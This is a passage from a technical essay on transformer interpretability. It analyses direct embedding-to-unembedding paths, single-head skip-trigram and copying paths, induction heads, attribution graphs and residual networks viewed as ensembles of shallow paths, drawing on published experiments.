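The direct path now correctly predicts "Obama" after "Barack", but it also strongly predicts a second "Obama" after "Obama". In any tied direct path, whenever the top prediction is a different token, that token has a longer vector than the current one. If we follow the top predictions from token to token, the vectors keep getting longer until we reach a token that predicts itself. A tied direct path therefore can't produce the loop in the four-token example ("Barack", "Obama", "won", full stop, "Barack") in any number of dimensions.

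Nor does it help to give each next token a fixed bonus $b$, as the final normalization's shift does. Suppose there were a loop of $n$ tokens in which each token's successor outscored it, with all of them sharing the same normalization divisor:

$$e_{k+1}\cdot e_k + b_{k+1} > \lVert e_k \rVert^2 + b_k$$

If we add up these inequalities around the loop, the bonuses cancel, which leaves $\sum_k e_{k+1}\cdot e_k > \sum_k \lVert e_k\rVert^2$. But this is impossible, because

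$$\sum_k \lVert e_k\rVert^2 - \sum_k e_{k+1}\cdot e_k = \tfrac12 \sum_k \lVert e_{k+1} - e_k\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

(In GPT-2, the learned scale together with the subtraction of the mean can disturb the symmetry slightly.)

Real embeddings differ in length. In Lopardo and colleagues' plot for the tied OLMo-1B after 10,000 training steps, embeddings get longer as tokens become more common, up to about 10,000 occurrences in their text sample, and then shorter again. A rare word can therefore have a more common partner with a longer embedding, and "Barack" and "Obama" could be such a pair.

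Tokens with similar embeddings are often the wrong candidates for the next token, though. *Representational Capacity* found that many tokens' nearest neighbours are variants of the same word, such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats", while related words such as "cat" and "dog" are less similar. In a tied model with this pattern, the direct path would favour "cats" after "cat", which is rarely right.

The direct path can be useful even if it ranks the current token first. Suppose that after "Barack" it gives logits of 5 to "Barack", 3 to "Obama" and 0 to the other 50,255 tokens. The probability of "Obama" is 0.0004, which is 20 times its probability under a uniform prediction. When "Obama" comes next, the loss is 7.83 nats, compared with 10.82 for the uniform prediction.

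If the score of "Barack" were 15 instead of 5, the loss would be 12.02 nats, which is worse than a uniform guess. A later module could bring the loss back to 7.83 nats by subtracting 15 from that score. The value of a tied direct path therefore depends heavily on how strongly it favours the current token and on how later modules adjust that token's score.

These limits don't seem to hurt the whole model much. In Kim's experiments, tying the tables of the ordinary 12-layer transformer lowered its loss from 2.865 to 2.851 nats, although he trained the tied version only once.

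### How much bigram information is worth

Kim's data also give a rough idea of how much a model can gain from the current token alone:

| Predictor | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Uniform guess over GPT-2's vocabulary | 10.82 |
| Bigram baseline | 5.24 |
| 12-layer transformer | 2.865 |

The bigram baseline is 5.6 nats better than a uniform guess, and the transformer is 8.0 nats better. So bigram information could account for about 70% of the transformer's advantage, and the other 2.4 nats require information from earlier tokens.

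This probably overstates the share. Kim's probes distinguish only the 8,192 most common tokens and treat the rest as a single class. If the bigram baseline uses the same classes, its task is easier than the transformer's, and its loss on the full vocabulary would be above 5.24 nats. A uniform guess over 8,193 classes has a loss of 9.01 nats, so the baseline would improve on it by only 3.8 nats.

Part of that gain comes from token frequencies alone, which a unigram baseline would measure. As a crude substitute, Kim's probes on the last layer of untrained networks predicted the next token with losses between 7.16 and 7.73 nats. A probe can learn token frequencies through its constant terms, so a well-trained probe shouldn't do worse than a unigram baseline. If these probes were well trained, the unigram loss is at least about 7.2 nats, and knowing the current token lowers the loss by about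 2 nats or more.

At best, the direct path alone can do roughly as well as the bigram baseline, though this limit isn't exact because the baseline is an estimate. There is no corresponding limit on how badly it can do. The path has too few dimensions to express every token pair, training may have left much of the prediction to other paths, and a large score for the current token can make the result worse than a uniform guess.

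We can infer even less from the baseline about the effect of removing the direct path from a complete model. If the first MLP, where the bigram subnetworks concentrate, supplies the same information, removing the path might barely raise the loss. It could also raise the loss by more than 5.6 nats, because later modules would still correct for scores that the path no longer supplied.

### Fading and erasure

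In many models, the embedding's share of the stream shrinks with depth. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, the stream's length grows by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, or almost fivefold. The embedding keeps its original length, so its share falls to about a fifth of what it was at layer 5. The final normalization also divides the direct path's scores by a larger number, so a lead of 3 for "Obama" would become 0.6, and its odds against another token would fall from 20:1 to less than 2:1.

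The stream may grow because modules can't easily remove old content. A module reads only a normalized copy of the stream, which lacks the information needed to subtract a vector of exactly the right length. It may be easier to outweigh the old content by adding larger vectors. But the growth isn't universal, and in some Pythia models the stream gets shorter over part of the network. Training could also compensate by making the embeddings longer. The growth is therefore a reason to suspect that the direct path matters little in deep models, but it doesn't measure the path's effect.

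Later modules can also remove earlier content, as *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* shows in a four-layer model with separate tables. Janiak, Rager and colleagues followed the output of one first-layer head, $b$, through the stream. At each point, they measured how much of it was still in the stream vector $a$:

$$\text{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}$$

A ratio of 1 means that all of the head's output remains. The ratio stayed near 1 until the end of the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's heads. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed about 91% of the first head's output. When the researchers blocked the first head's output from reaching the inputs that determine what these heads write, the ratio stayed at 0.91. The later heads were therefore mostly responding to what the first head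 had written.

Erasure causes errors in direct logit attribution because the method ignores how later modules respond to a module's output. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution to the logit difference between the model's top two tokens.

The researchers also built four prompts on which the method is misleading. One prompt says that something in a cupboard is either on the top or on the bottom, but stops before the word "bottom", which the model correctly predicts. According to direct logit attribution, the first-layer head raises the logit for "bottom" relative to "top". But its apparent contribution was just as large when the researchers gave the head unrelated text as input, so the head wasn't using the prompt to choose between the words. Four other heads also had large apparent effects, but those changed a great deal when the researchers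 replaced the heads' input in the same way.

For the embedding, direct logit attribution gives exactly the direct path's term, so we should be equally careful about treating that term as the embedding's effect. The experiment covered a head's output, not the embedding. But in a tied model, the direct path tends to favour repeating the current token, so later modules could usefully erase the part of the embedding that does this and keep the part that raises the logit for "Obama".

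The direct path's own term would stay the same, because the cancellation belongs to the paths through those later modules.

### Weakening or replacing the embedding

Lys and colleagues tested whether the residual connections carry too much of the current token forward. They trained GPT-2-style models with 150 million parameters and 12 layers on 10 billion tokens, and weakened the residual connection at one layer at a time:

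$$x_{\ell+1} = \alpha\, x_\ell + F_\ell(\text{LN}(x_\ell))$$

Here $F_\ell$ is the layer's computation and $\alpha$ is less than 1. The connection was reduced rather than removed because removing it ($\alpha = 0$) made training worse.

The change multiplied the direct path by $\alpha$ no matter which layer they applied it to, because that path uses the residual connection at every layer. At a later layer, it also weakened the output of all the earlier modules. It weakened the embedding alone only at the first layer, where it consistently improved the validation loss.

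The gains were small. On four sets of text, fixed weakening raised the scores by 0.10 to 0.39 points, from baselines between 28 and 39. In another version, the model learned where to weaken the connection. It did so at the final layer, and the scores rose by 0.29 to 0.76 points. The results include no measure of spread across repeated runs, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

Even if the gains are real, they don't show that the direct path is harmful, because the model can undo the change. If training multiplies the embeddings by $1/\alpha$, the residual connection carries the original vector again:

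$$\alpha\,\frac{x_0}{\alpha} + F_0\!\left(\text{LN}\!\left(\frac{x_0}{\alpha}\right)\right) = x_0 + F_0(\text{LN}(x_0))$$

The scaling doesn't affect the first layer's computation because normalization removes it. In a tied model, the final normalization's scale and shift can compensate for the larger output vectors. The weakened network can therefore represent the same functions as the original. Any improvement must come from how training proceeds, perhaps because the embeddings start out too large relative to the first layer's output.

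Kim removed the current token from the direct path in one version of his Sequential model. The model has separate state and prediction stacks, and its direct path goes from the prediction stack's own embedding of the current token to the unembedding. Kim replaced this embedding with a single learned placeholder, the same for every token, so the direct path could give each next token only a fixed score.

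The loss rose from 2.801 to 2.805 nats, which is within Kim's threshold for a tie. At 327 million parameters outside the vocabulary tables, the placeholder version did slightly better, with 2.609 nats against 2.611. So a model can do without direct bigram information if it trains without it. But the current token's information was still available, because the prediction stack can attend to the state at its own position, and a single attention head is enough to bring that information into the prediction stream.

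Models that train with the embedding rely on it. Swapping the embedding and the placeholder after training raised the loss by 0.94 to 1.33 nats, whichever input the model had trained with. The swap affects every path that starts from the prediction stack's input, including those through its heads and MLPs, so we can't tell how much of the increase comes from the direct path.

A cleaner test would subtract only the direct path's scores from the logits of a trained model. With the divisor $\sigma$ fixed at its value from the original run, the new logits would be

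$$\text{logits}_i - \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\, W_U W_E\, t_i$$

where $W_U$ absorbs the other parts of normalization. All heads and MLPs would keep their original outputs, so the change in loss would measure the direct path's value when combined with the others. Subtracting only each token's difference from the average embedding would isolate information about the current token.

This test would take little compute, but nobody seems to have published results from it for a full-size model. Elhage and colleagues measured the direct path alone as the first step of their path-length analysis, but in a small model without MLPs. Chang and Bergen tested the two tables without the layers in models of up to a billion parameters, but they reported correlations instead of losses.

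### Shortcuts that designers add

Some recent models have extra routes for token information. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes transformers in which most weights are zero, to make their workings easier to understand. The researchers added a bigram table with an entry for every pair of tokens, so that the few nonzero weights don't have to memorize bigram frequencies. The model adds the current token's entries directly to the final logits. Unlike $W_U W_E$, this direct path is not limited by the model's dimension. The researchers evidently thought bigram information was worth supplying separately, but this doesn't show that ordinary models supply it through $W_U W_E$.

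DeepSeek's Engram, which *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) introduced, adds information inside the network. It looks up vectors for short sequences of tokens and adds them to the stream at layers 2 and 15. As *Memory Grafting* (2026) sets out, the sequences always end with the current token and have at least two tokens:

$$g_{t,n} = \big(P(x_{t-n+1}), \dots, P(x_t)\big), \qquad n \ge 2$$

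Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $P$ merges tokens with equivalent text, such as upper-case and lower-case versions of a word. There are too many possible sequences to give each its own row, so a hash function assigns them to rows of several large tables, and different sequences can share a row.

A gate then controls how much of the retrieved vector is added. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) explains that the gate compares the vector with the stream's current state and reduces the vector's contribution when the two match poorly. The gate tends to open for fixed phrases and multi-token names. At the "Obama" position, for example, the module can look up "Barack Obama" as a unit.

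Engram is therefore not a direct path. It always uses at least one earlier token, so the bigram limit $H_1$ doesn't apply to its predictions. Its gate also depends on everything earlier modules have written to the stream, much as attention patterns do.

DeepSeek now uses Engram at a much larger scale. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion Engram parameters, split between modules in its second and fifteenth layers that handle sequences of two to four tokens. DeepSeek chose these layers to balance memory use during training, so the modules' positions aren't evidence of where a transition occurs.

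Other designs are closer to a shortcut for single tokens. *NGM* (2026) surveys several that retrieve learned vectors for single tokens or short sequences. NGM itself needs no extra training because it builds its vectors for sequences from the model's existing token embeddings.

These designs don't necessarily contradict Lys and colleagues' result, although they add token information and Lys and colleagues weakened it. Weakening the residual connection affects everything in the stream equally, while Engram adds information about particular phrases and can suppress it when it doesn't fit the context. In long-context tests, a 27-billion-parameter model with Engram clearly outperformed a comparable model without it, both at equal training compute and at equal pretraining loss. We can't attribute this gain to short paths, because every layer after the lookup can use the retrieved vector.

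## Paths through a single attention head

Unlike the direct path, a path through one head can use an earlier token, so "2008" can affect the prediction after "Obama". Two tables determine what such a path does, each with one row and one column per vocabulary item. In the notation of *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025), they are

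$$M_{QK} = W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_K W_E, \qquad M_{OV} = W_U W_O W_V W_E$$

Elhage and colleagues call $M_{QK}$ the QK circuit and $M_{OV}$ the OV circuit. If the head is in the first layer and we ignore position, an entry of $M_{QK}$ is the attention score between a current token and an earlier one. An entry of $M_{OV}$ is the amount the head adds to the logit of a possible next token when it attends fully to the earlier token. The current token affects the head's contribution to the logits only through the attention weights. If "Obama" and "Clinton" give an earlier "2008" the same weight, attending to "2008" changes the logits by the same amount after either name.

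### One skip-trigram in numbers

A skip-trigram involves three tokens: an earlier token, the current one and a possible next one. Our example is "2008 … Obama won". Suppose the text so far is "In 2008 Barack Obama" and one head has these entries:

| Token attended to | QK score from "Obama" | Attention weight | OV entry for "won" | Added to the logit of "won" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "In" | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
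| "2008" | 3 | 0.81 | 2.5 | 2.024 |
| "Barack" | 1 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.055 |
| "Obama" | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

The softmax turns the scores into weights. The weight on "2008" is $e^3$ divided by $e^0 + e^3 + e^1 + e^0$, or 20.1 / 24.8. In total, the head adds 2.079 to the logit of "won", which multiplies its odds by about 8 against any token whose logit the head doesn't change. Replacing "2008" with a word that has zeros in both tables would reduce this factor to 1.27.

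QK scores are comparable only for the same current token, because the softmax depends only on differences.

Elhage and colleagues read skip-trigrams off the largest entries in the tables of small one-layer models without MLPs. One of them is "Israel … K" followed by "nes", which makes sense as part of "Knesset", Israel's parliament. Others involve words that the tokenizer splits. For example, it splits "Ralph" into "R" and "alph" when there is no space in front, and some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and promote "alph".

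### Why one head also promotes "keep … in bay"

A single head can't represent every set of skip-trigrams. Suppose it helps with both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The earlier token is "keep" in both, so the head needs positive OV entries from "keep" to "mind" and to "bay". We can set these to 3 and 2:

| Current token | Attention to "keep" | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
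| "in" | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| "at" | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The head also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Changing the attention weights would scale both additions in a row together, so "mind" would always gain one and a half times as much as "bay". In general, a head's effect has the form

$$f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\, f_2(a,c)$$

where $a$ is the earlier token, $b$ the current one and $c$ the next. For a fixed $a$, this is a column of attention weights times a row of OV entries, which is a matrix of rank one. Promoting only the two real phrases takes a matrix of rank two, and therefore two heads. The direct path can hide part of the error by giving "bay" a low score after "in", but it would do so in every text, with or without "keep".

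Elhage and colleagues often saw errors of this kind, although they chose their published examples partly because they were interesting. They didn't measure how much the errors increase the loss. They expected other parts of larger models to partly mask the errors.

### Ten copying heads out of twelve

Most heads in the one-layer models mainly copy. Attending to a token raises the logit of that token and, to a lesser extent, of similar ones. The QK circuit limits this copying by directing attention mostly to tokens that could plausibly follow the current one.

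To measure copying, Elhage and colleagues used the eigenvalues of the OV circuit. An eigenvector $v$ is a weighted mix of tokens for which

$$M_{OV}\, v = \lambda v$$

If $\lambda$ is a positive real number, attending to that mix raises the logits of the same mix, so a copying head should have mostly positive eigenvalues. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, and many complex ones. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying to a significant degree, which agreed with what the researchers saw in the tables.

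This doesn't require building the full table, because the nonzero eigenvalues of $(W_U W_O)(W_V W_E)$ are the same as those of $(W_V W_E)(W_U W_O)$, which has only 64 rows and columns if the head has 64 dimensions.

The measure can mislead, because the eigenvectors need not be perpendicular. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, with one column for each attended token:

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -3 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

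The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's logit. The eigenvalues always add up to the sum of the diagonal entries (here 3), so positive eigenvalues imply copying on average. Elhage and colleagues also looked at the diagonals directly and found most entries positive.

### Conversion inside the head

When a head turns "2008" into a higher score for "won", the conversion could in principle happen in the embedding or unembedding table, as on the direct path. But all heads share those tables, so if one head turns "France" into "Paris" and another turns it into "French", the difference must come from the heads' own matrices. These paths therefore fit the per-path reading, since each contains a module that does the conversion.

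Paths through a single attention head fit poorly with the view that representations are converted at one common location. If paths through heads in two different layers are useful, and each of those heads converts representations, then conversion happens in at least two places.

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, looked for such heads in six models, the largest of which was Llama-3.1 70B. They computed $M_{OV}$ for every head and tested it on 20 relations, such as country to capital. A head's score for a relation was the share of word pairs it got right. It got "France" right, for example, if "Paris" was among its top 10 outputs in most models, or its top 25 in the Llama models. They counted a head as implementing a relation if it scored at least 15%.

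Most of these heads were in the middle and upper layers. For any one relation, many heads had intermediate scores, so even a single kind of conversion was usually spread over much of the model. The researchers then zeroed the heads with the highest scores, up to 150 of them, and tested the model on questions that needed the relation. These are the accuracies for Pythia 12B:

| Relation | Intact model | Without the relation's heads | Without random heads |
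|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Country to language | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Year to following year | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Copying a name | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Copying any token | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

The tables pick out heads that matter. In Llama-3.1 8B, a head's score for mapping countries to capitals correlated at 0.85 with how often its real outputs promoted the capital. However, zeroing a head also removes the longer paths through it, so the resulting accuracies don't measure the short paths alone.

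The useful paths may also include one more step than $M_{OV}$ implies. *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention* (2024) describes a similar analysis of three heads in layer 16 of a model. That analysis worked better when the token first passed through the first MLP. With that change, one head turned objects into their categories and another tended to copy. The first MLP could therefore be a shared early step on many useful paths, which gives some support to the common-location reading. But the heads did different things with the same MLP output, so at least part of the conversion still happened in the heads.

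A behaviour can also span several heads and layers. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, trained sparse models to imitate the attention layers of an 18-layer transformer. When they restricted each learned feature to a single head, the models needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. A single sparse model covering the value vectors of both layer 4 and layer 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate models. A path through one head may therefore be only part of what the network does with a piece of information.

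### Does copying convert anything?

Copying is harder to classify, because the same token is both input and output. Suppose a head attends to "Sally" and raises the logit of "Sally". Whether it has to change the vector depends on the tables. If the embedding of "Sally" is (1, 0) and the tables are tied, its unembedding vector is also (1, 0), so a head that passes the vector on unchanged gives "Sally" a logit of 1. In an untied model, the unembedding vector might be (0, 1). The unchanged vector would then give a logit of 0, and the head needs a quarter turn:

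$$W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{OV}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The entry in $M_{OV}$ is 1 in both cases. The eigenvalue measure uses only $M_{OV}$, so it can't distinguish a head that moves a vector from one that also rotates it.

The head clearly converts the vector in the untied case, but in the tied case it changes only the vector's position. The vector for "Sally" describes the current token at its own position, and the same vector is output-oriented at a later position where "Sally" comes next. We could call this conversion too, but then every head that moves anything to another position would convert, and no path through such a head could count against the per-path reading. It seems better to require some change in the vector, which makes a pure copying head in a tied model a counterexample to that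 reading. Real heads aren't this pure, since each can pass on only part of a vector, though that part may be enough to identify the token.

Larger models also copy in ways that clearly involve later conversion. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. They took one head's output on a text with something to copy, inserted it into a run on a text with nothing to copy, and measured how much more likely the copied token became. Some heads copied the next token. Others promoted a later token of a multi-token word, suggesting that they carried the whole word. These "concept" heads were mostly in early to middle layers, while the token-copying heads were more scattered and often in late layers.

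After 32 token-copying heads were removed from Llama-2-7B, the model paraphrased a sentence that it had been repeating exactly. After the same change, Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. Removing concept heads hurt performance on translation, synonym and antonym tasks, but had little effect on exact copying.

In another test, the researchers took the outputs of 80 concept heads from a prompt for translating a word from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. Llama-2-7B then tended to produce the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. The heads had copied the word's meaning, and other parts of the model determined the language. On these paths, at least some of the conversion to an output token happens after the copying head.

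### Induction heads

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) uses a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends at a second "Aunt". An induction head can copy "Sally" from after the first "Aunt", which gives the right prediction.

The copied content may take a short path, from the embedding of "Sally" through the induction head to the logits. The path-patching results for a two-layer model support this, since content straight from the embedding explained most of the induction heads' effect. Lys and colleagues mention induction heads as circuits that override local context. The stream at the current token, the second "Aunt", has to change from "Aunt" to "Sally", but the path that brings in "Sally" never contains "Aunt" and doesn't go through that change.

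The attention pattern, however, depends on an earlier previous-token head, which writes information about "Aunt" at the position of "Sally". At the second "Aunt", the induction head's query then matches this information. If the previous-token head $h_1$ puts all its attention on the preceding token, the induction head $h_2$ gives position $j$ a score that includes the term

$$(W_E t_i)^\top\, W_{QK}^{h_2}\, W_{OV}^{h_1}\, W_E\, t_{j-1}$$

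This term is large when the current token $t_i$ is the same as $t_{j-1}$, the token before position $j$. Elhage and colleagues tested the mechanism on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary language statistics don't help, and the heads still attended to the positions just after earlier copies of the current token.

*Induction in Both Directions* (2026) measured this dependence in six masked diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one. In the selected induction heads, the term in which a first-layer head supplied both the query and the key added between 2.7 and 8.3 to the attention score, and every other term added less than 2.4. A difference of 2.7 makes one position's weight about 15 times another's, and a difference of 8.3 makes it about 4,000 times as large. In larger models, the earlier step may involve several heads. *Interpreting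 Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes heads that share previous-token behaviour but use non-overlapping parts of the stream.

### Is the path short if its routing is deep?

Suppose a text consists of 50 different random tokens and then begins to repeat them. A single copying head adds 15 to a token's own logit at full attention and affects nothing else. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and no other paths, the loss would be:

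| Attention over the first 50 tokens | OV entry | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 15 | 10.53 |
| All on the right token | 15 | 0.02 |
| Even | 1,000 | 3.91 |

With an OV entry of 15, almost all of the gain over a uniform guess (10.82 nats) depends on attending to the right token. With a very large entry, a head that attends evenly could narrow the candidates to the 50 tokens in the text, which lowers the loss by 6.9 nats. The remaining 3.9 nats depend on choosing among those tokens, and no change to the OV circuit can remove them.

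The path can still reasonably be called short. The per-path reading concerns modules that convert the information on a path, and the previous-token head never processes the vector for "Sally". It only affects how much of that vector the induction head moves. If the induction head moves the vector without converting it, no module on the path has converted the information.

A defender of the per-path reading could reply that the matching step is the conversion. It turns a fact about the input, that "Sally" followed "Aunt" before, into a prediction that "Sally" will follow again. In random text, nothing else distinguishes "Sally" from the other candidates. This seems to describe correctly how much computation the prediction needs. But the matching step produces an attention weight, so it can't be located by measuring when the residual stream changes from representing the current token to representing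 the next one.

Induction heads have a short value path, so they are evidence that token content can reach the output through few modules, but not that few modules are enough to make the prediction. The skip-trigrams of a first-layer head are a clearer case, because their routing is shallow too.

### Short paths in large models

Attribution graphs are one source of evidence from larger models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds them by replacing a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can each write to several later layers. The paper adds back the transcoder's errors and freezes the attention patterns and normalization for the text being studied. The effect of one feature on another, or on a logit, is then a sum of linear contributions.

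Researchers studied how an 18-layer model completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" with "DAG" after an initial "N". Features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" promoted features for the right letters, but each set of word features also had a direct edge to the "DAG" logit that passed through no further MLP. Features for "Michael Jordan" had a similar direct edge to the "basketball" logit. Suppressing the "Michael Jordan" features strongly affected the prediction, but it also disturbed the longer routes through other features.

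An edge in these graphs can represent a longer path through the model, because it can include several attention heads in a row and because a feature such as "Michael Jordan" is already the product of earlier layers. The graphs' average path length of 2.3 steps from embeddings to logits therefore doesn't mean that most useful paths enter two or three modules. Path length also depends on the transcoder. The average was 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer, and on one prompt about capitals, a chain of seven steps through "Copenhagen" features collapsed into features at layer 1 with the cross-layer version.

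The graph of the "Aunt Sally" text for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger Anthropic model, has a strong direct edge from "Sally" features to the "Sally" logit. These features also feed "say Sally" features at the second "Aunt", which promote the same output. The model therefore seems to use both a direct route to the logits and one that passes through an intermediate representation of the output.

More recent evidence comes from heads that retrieve information from long texts. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* studies these heads in six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using questions whose answers require some inference from the text. For example, a head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" but write a vector that promotes "Yuki", the name of a character connected with it. Gema, Alex and Minervini scored each head by how much it added directly to the correct answer's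 logit from the relevant passage, compared with the rest of the text.

They then replaced the queries of the 50 highest-scoring heads with average queries, which disrupted where those heads attended. In Qwen3-8B, a measure of overlap with the correct answers fell from 0.401 to 0.000. It fell to 0.292 when the 50 heads were chosen by the best earlier method, which selects heads by whether the tokens they attend to match the output. Replacing the queries of random heads made little difference. The same was true for heads whose contributions to the right answer came mostly from elsewhere in the text, so the result isn't just a consequence of removing large contributions to the answer.

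This is good evidence that heads' direct writes help identify important heads, but not that each write is important by itself. When the researchers ranked individual heads by activation patching, which includes effects through later modules, only 2 of the top 10 in Qwen3-8B were the same. The paths into the heads may also be long, because many of the selected heads were in late layers, where earlier modules could already have added "Yuki" to the vector at "Eiffel Tower". None of these studies measures how much a large model's loss depends on single-head paths from the bare embeddings.

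### What frozen attention leaves out

With frozen attention, an attribution graph can show that information about "Sally" moved to the second "Aunt", but not why the heads attended to "Sally". Changing the first "Aunt" to "Uncle" would remove the match the induction heads rely on. A calculation that kept the old attention pattern would miss this effect and count only what "Aunt" contributed through the vectors the heads moved. In the acronym example, "National" had little measured influence on the output, and Ameisen and colleagues suspected it mainly affected attention.

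Kamath and colleagues addressed this by splitting attention scores into products of features at the two positions. For the heads that carried "Sally" forward, the scores depended partly on a general match with names and partly on a more specific one with names of aunts and uncles. To test this, they chose roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads and removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from "Sally" only where those heads computed their attention scores. The heads could still copy the same content, but Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped predicting "Sally" and gave generic names for aunts.

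Sometimes attention routing determines nearly all of the answer. When the question was whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads attended to "banana" and led to "Yes", but when the question said red, another set attended to the same word and led to "No". Both sets read largely similar features from "banana", and the colour in the question determined which set attended. In a multiple-choice question, features that marked the correct answer steered attention to the right option, so the short edge from the letter "B" to the output did not include the step that selected B.

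These scores don't fully explain an attention pattern, because positions compete in the softmax. A head may attend to "Sally" because "Sally" scores high or because every other position scores low. Jermyn and colleagues also found signs that where heads attend and what they move are linked in trained models. Studying the OV circuit alone may therefore capture only part of a single mechanism.

Unfreezing the attention and taking gradients doesn't solve the problem either. The derivative of a position's attention weight $A$ with respect to that position's score is $A(1-A)$, which is 0.25 when $A$ is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when $A$ is 0.99. As Elhage and colleagues point out, a gradient-based method can therefore assign almost no credit to the first "Aunt" when an induction head puts nearly all its attention on "Sally", even though the head would attend elsewhere without that token.

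## Residual networks as collections of shallow networks

The idea that a residual network is a collection of short routes comes from image recognition. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied image classifiers with more than 100 layers and found that removing almost any part of one had little effect. They explained this by arguing that a deep residual network behaves like many shallow networks working together. If transformers do too, useful information may not need to pass through any particular layer, including one where a transition supposedly happens.

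### Unrolling three blocks

These classifiers consist of residual blocks, each a short sequence of convolutions, normalizations and ReLUs with a shortcut around it. Block $i$ adds its output to its input:

$$y_i = y_{i-1} + f_i(y_{i-1})$$

Substituting this formula into itself for three blocks gives

$$y_3 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big) + f_3\Big(y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big)\Big)$$

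A path either enters or skips each block, so three blocks give $2^3 = 8$ paths: one skips every block, three enter one block, three enter two, and one enters all three. However, the formula has only four terms because $f_2$ and $f_3$ each process the sum of what arrives along several paths.

A network with $n$ blocks has $2^n$ paths, and $\binom{n}{k}$ of them have length $k$. Path lengths therefore follow a binomial distribution with a mean of $n/2$. The main test network had 54 blocks, so it had about 18 quadrillion paths with an average length of 27. More than 95% of them pass through 19 to 35 blocks.

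### Deleting and reordering blocks

Veit and colleagues trained this network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, then deleted one block at a time, leaving only its shortcut. Each deletion removes half of all paths, but the error hardly changed for most blocks. In a 15-layer network without shortcuts, deleting any layer reduced the accuracy to chance. A 66-block residual network trained on the larger ImageNet dataset gave similar results to the 54-block one.

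The error rose smoothly as more blocks were deleted at random. It was about 6% for the full network and about 20% with 10 blocks deleted, and performance dropped severely with 20 deleted. The paper gives the fraction of paths left after 10 deletions as roughly $10^{-6}$, but the correct fraction is $2^{44}/2^{54} = 2^{-10}$, or about one in a thousand.

Deletion affects long paths much more than short ones. If $d$ of $n$ blocks are gone, the share of paths of length $x$ that survive is $\binom{n-d}{x}/\binom{n}{x}$. For the 54-block network this gives:

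| Path length | Number of paths | Share left after deleting 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 54 | 81% |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 34% |
| 11 | 96 billion | 8% |
| 17 | 47 trillion | 1.5% |
| 27 | 1.9 quadrillion | 0.04% |

The direct path survives every deletion, so these experiments can't measure how useful it is.

In a third experiment, they swapped random pairs of blocks, which creates paths that the network never used in training. Again the error rose smoothly with the amount of disorder. They take this as a sign of an ensemble, since the average of many separate models also gets worse gradually as models are removed. But performance would also decline gradually in a single chain of blocks that each make a small correction.

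### Which paths carry the gradient

They also measured how much gradient reaches the input along paths of each length. The gradient describes how a small change would affect the loss, and training uses it to adjust the weights. To sample a path of length $k$, they ran images forward through the trained network as usual, then picked $k$ blocks at random for the backward pass. They sent the gradient only through the insides of those blocks and only along the shortcuts of the others. They did this 1,000 times for each length.

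The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. For each path length, multiplying the average gradient size by the number of paths gave a total, and almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks. These make up 0.45% of all paths, or about 82 trillion.

A simple model reproduces this range. If each block passes on a quarter of the gradient, the total for length $k$ is proportional to

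$$\binom{54}{k}\left(\tfrac14\right)^k$$

This is also a binomial distribution, with a mean of 10.8 and a standard deviation of 2.9, so nearly all of the total lies between 5 and 17. The direct path carries about 4 million times as much gradient as any one path of length 11, but there are 96 billion paths of that length, so the direct path's share is 0.0006%. The 54 single-block paths together account for 0.008%. The "short" paths that dominate training in this network are much longer than the direct and single-module paths that could refute the per-path reading.

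Adding up gradient sizes also ignores direction. Gradients from different paths can cancel, so the totals don't show exactly how much each path length contributes to training.

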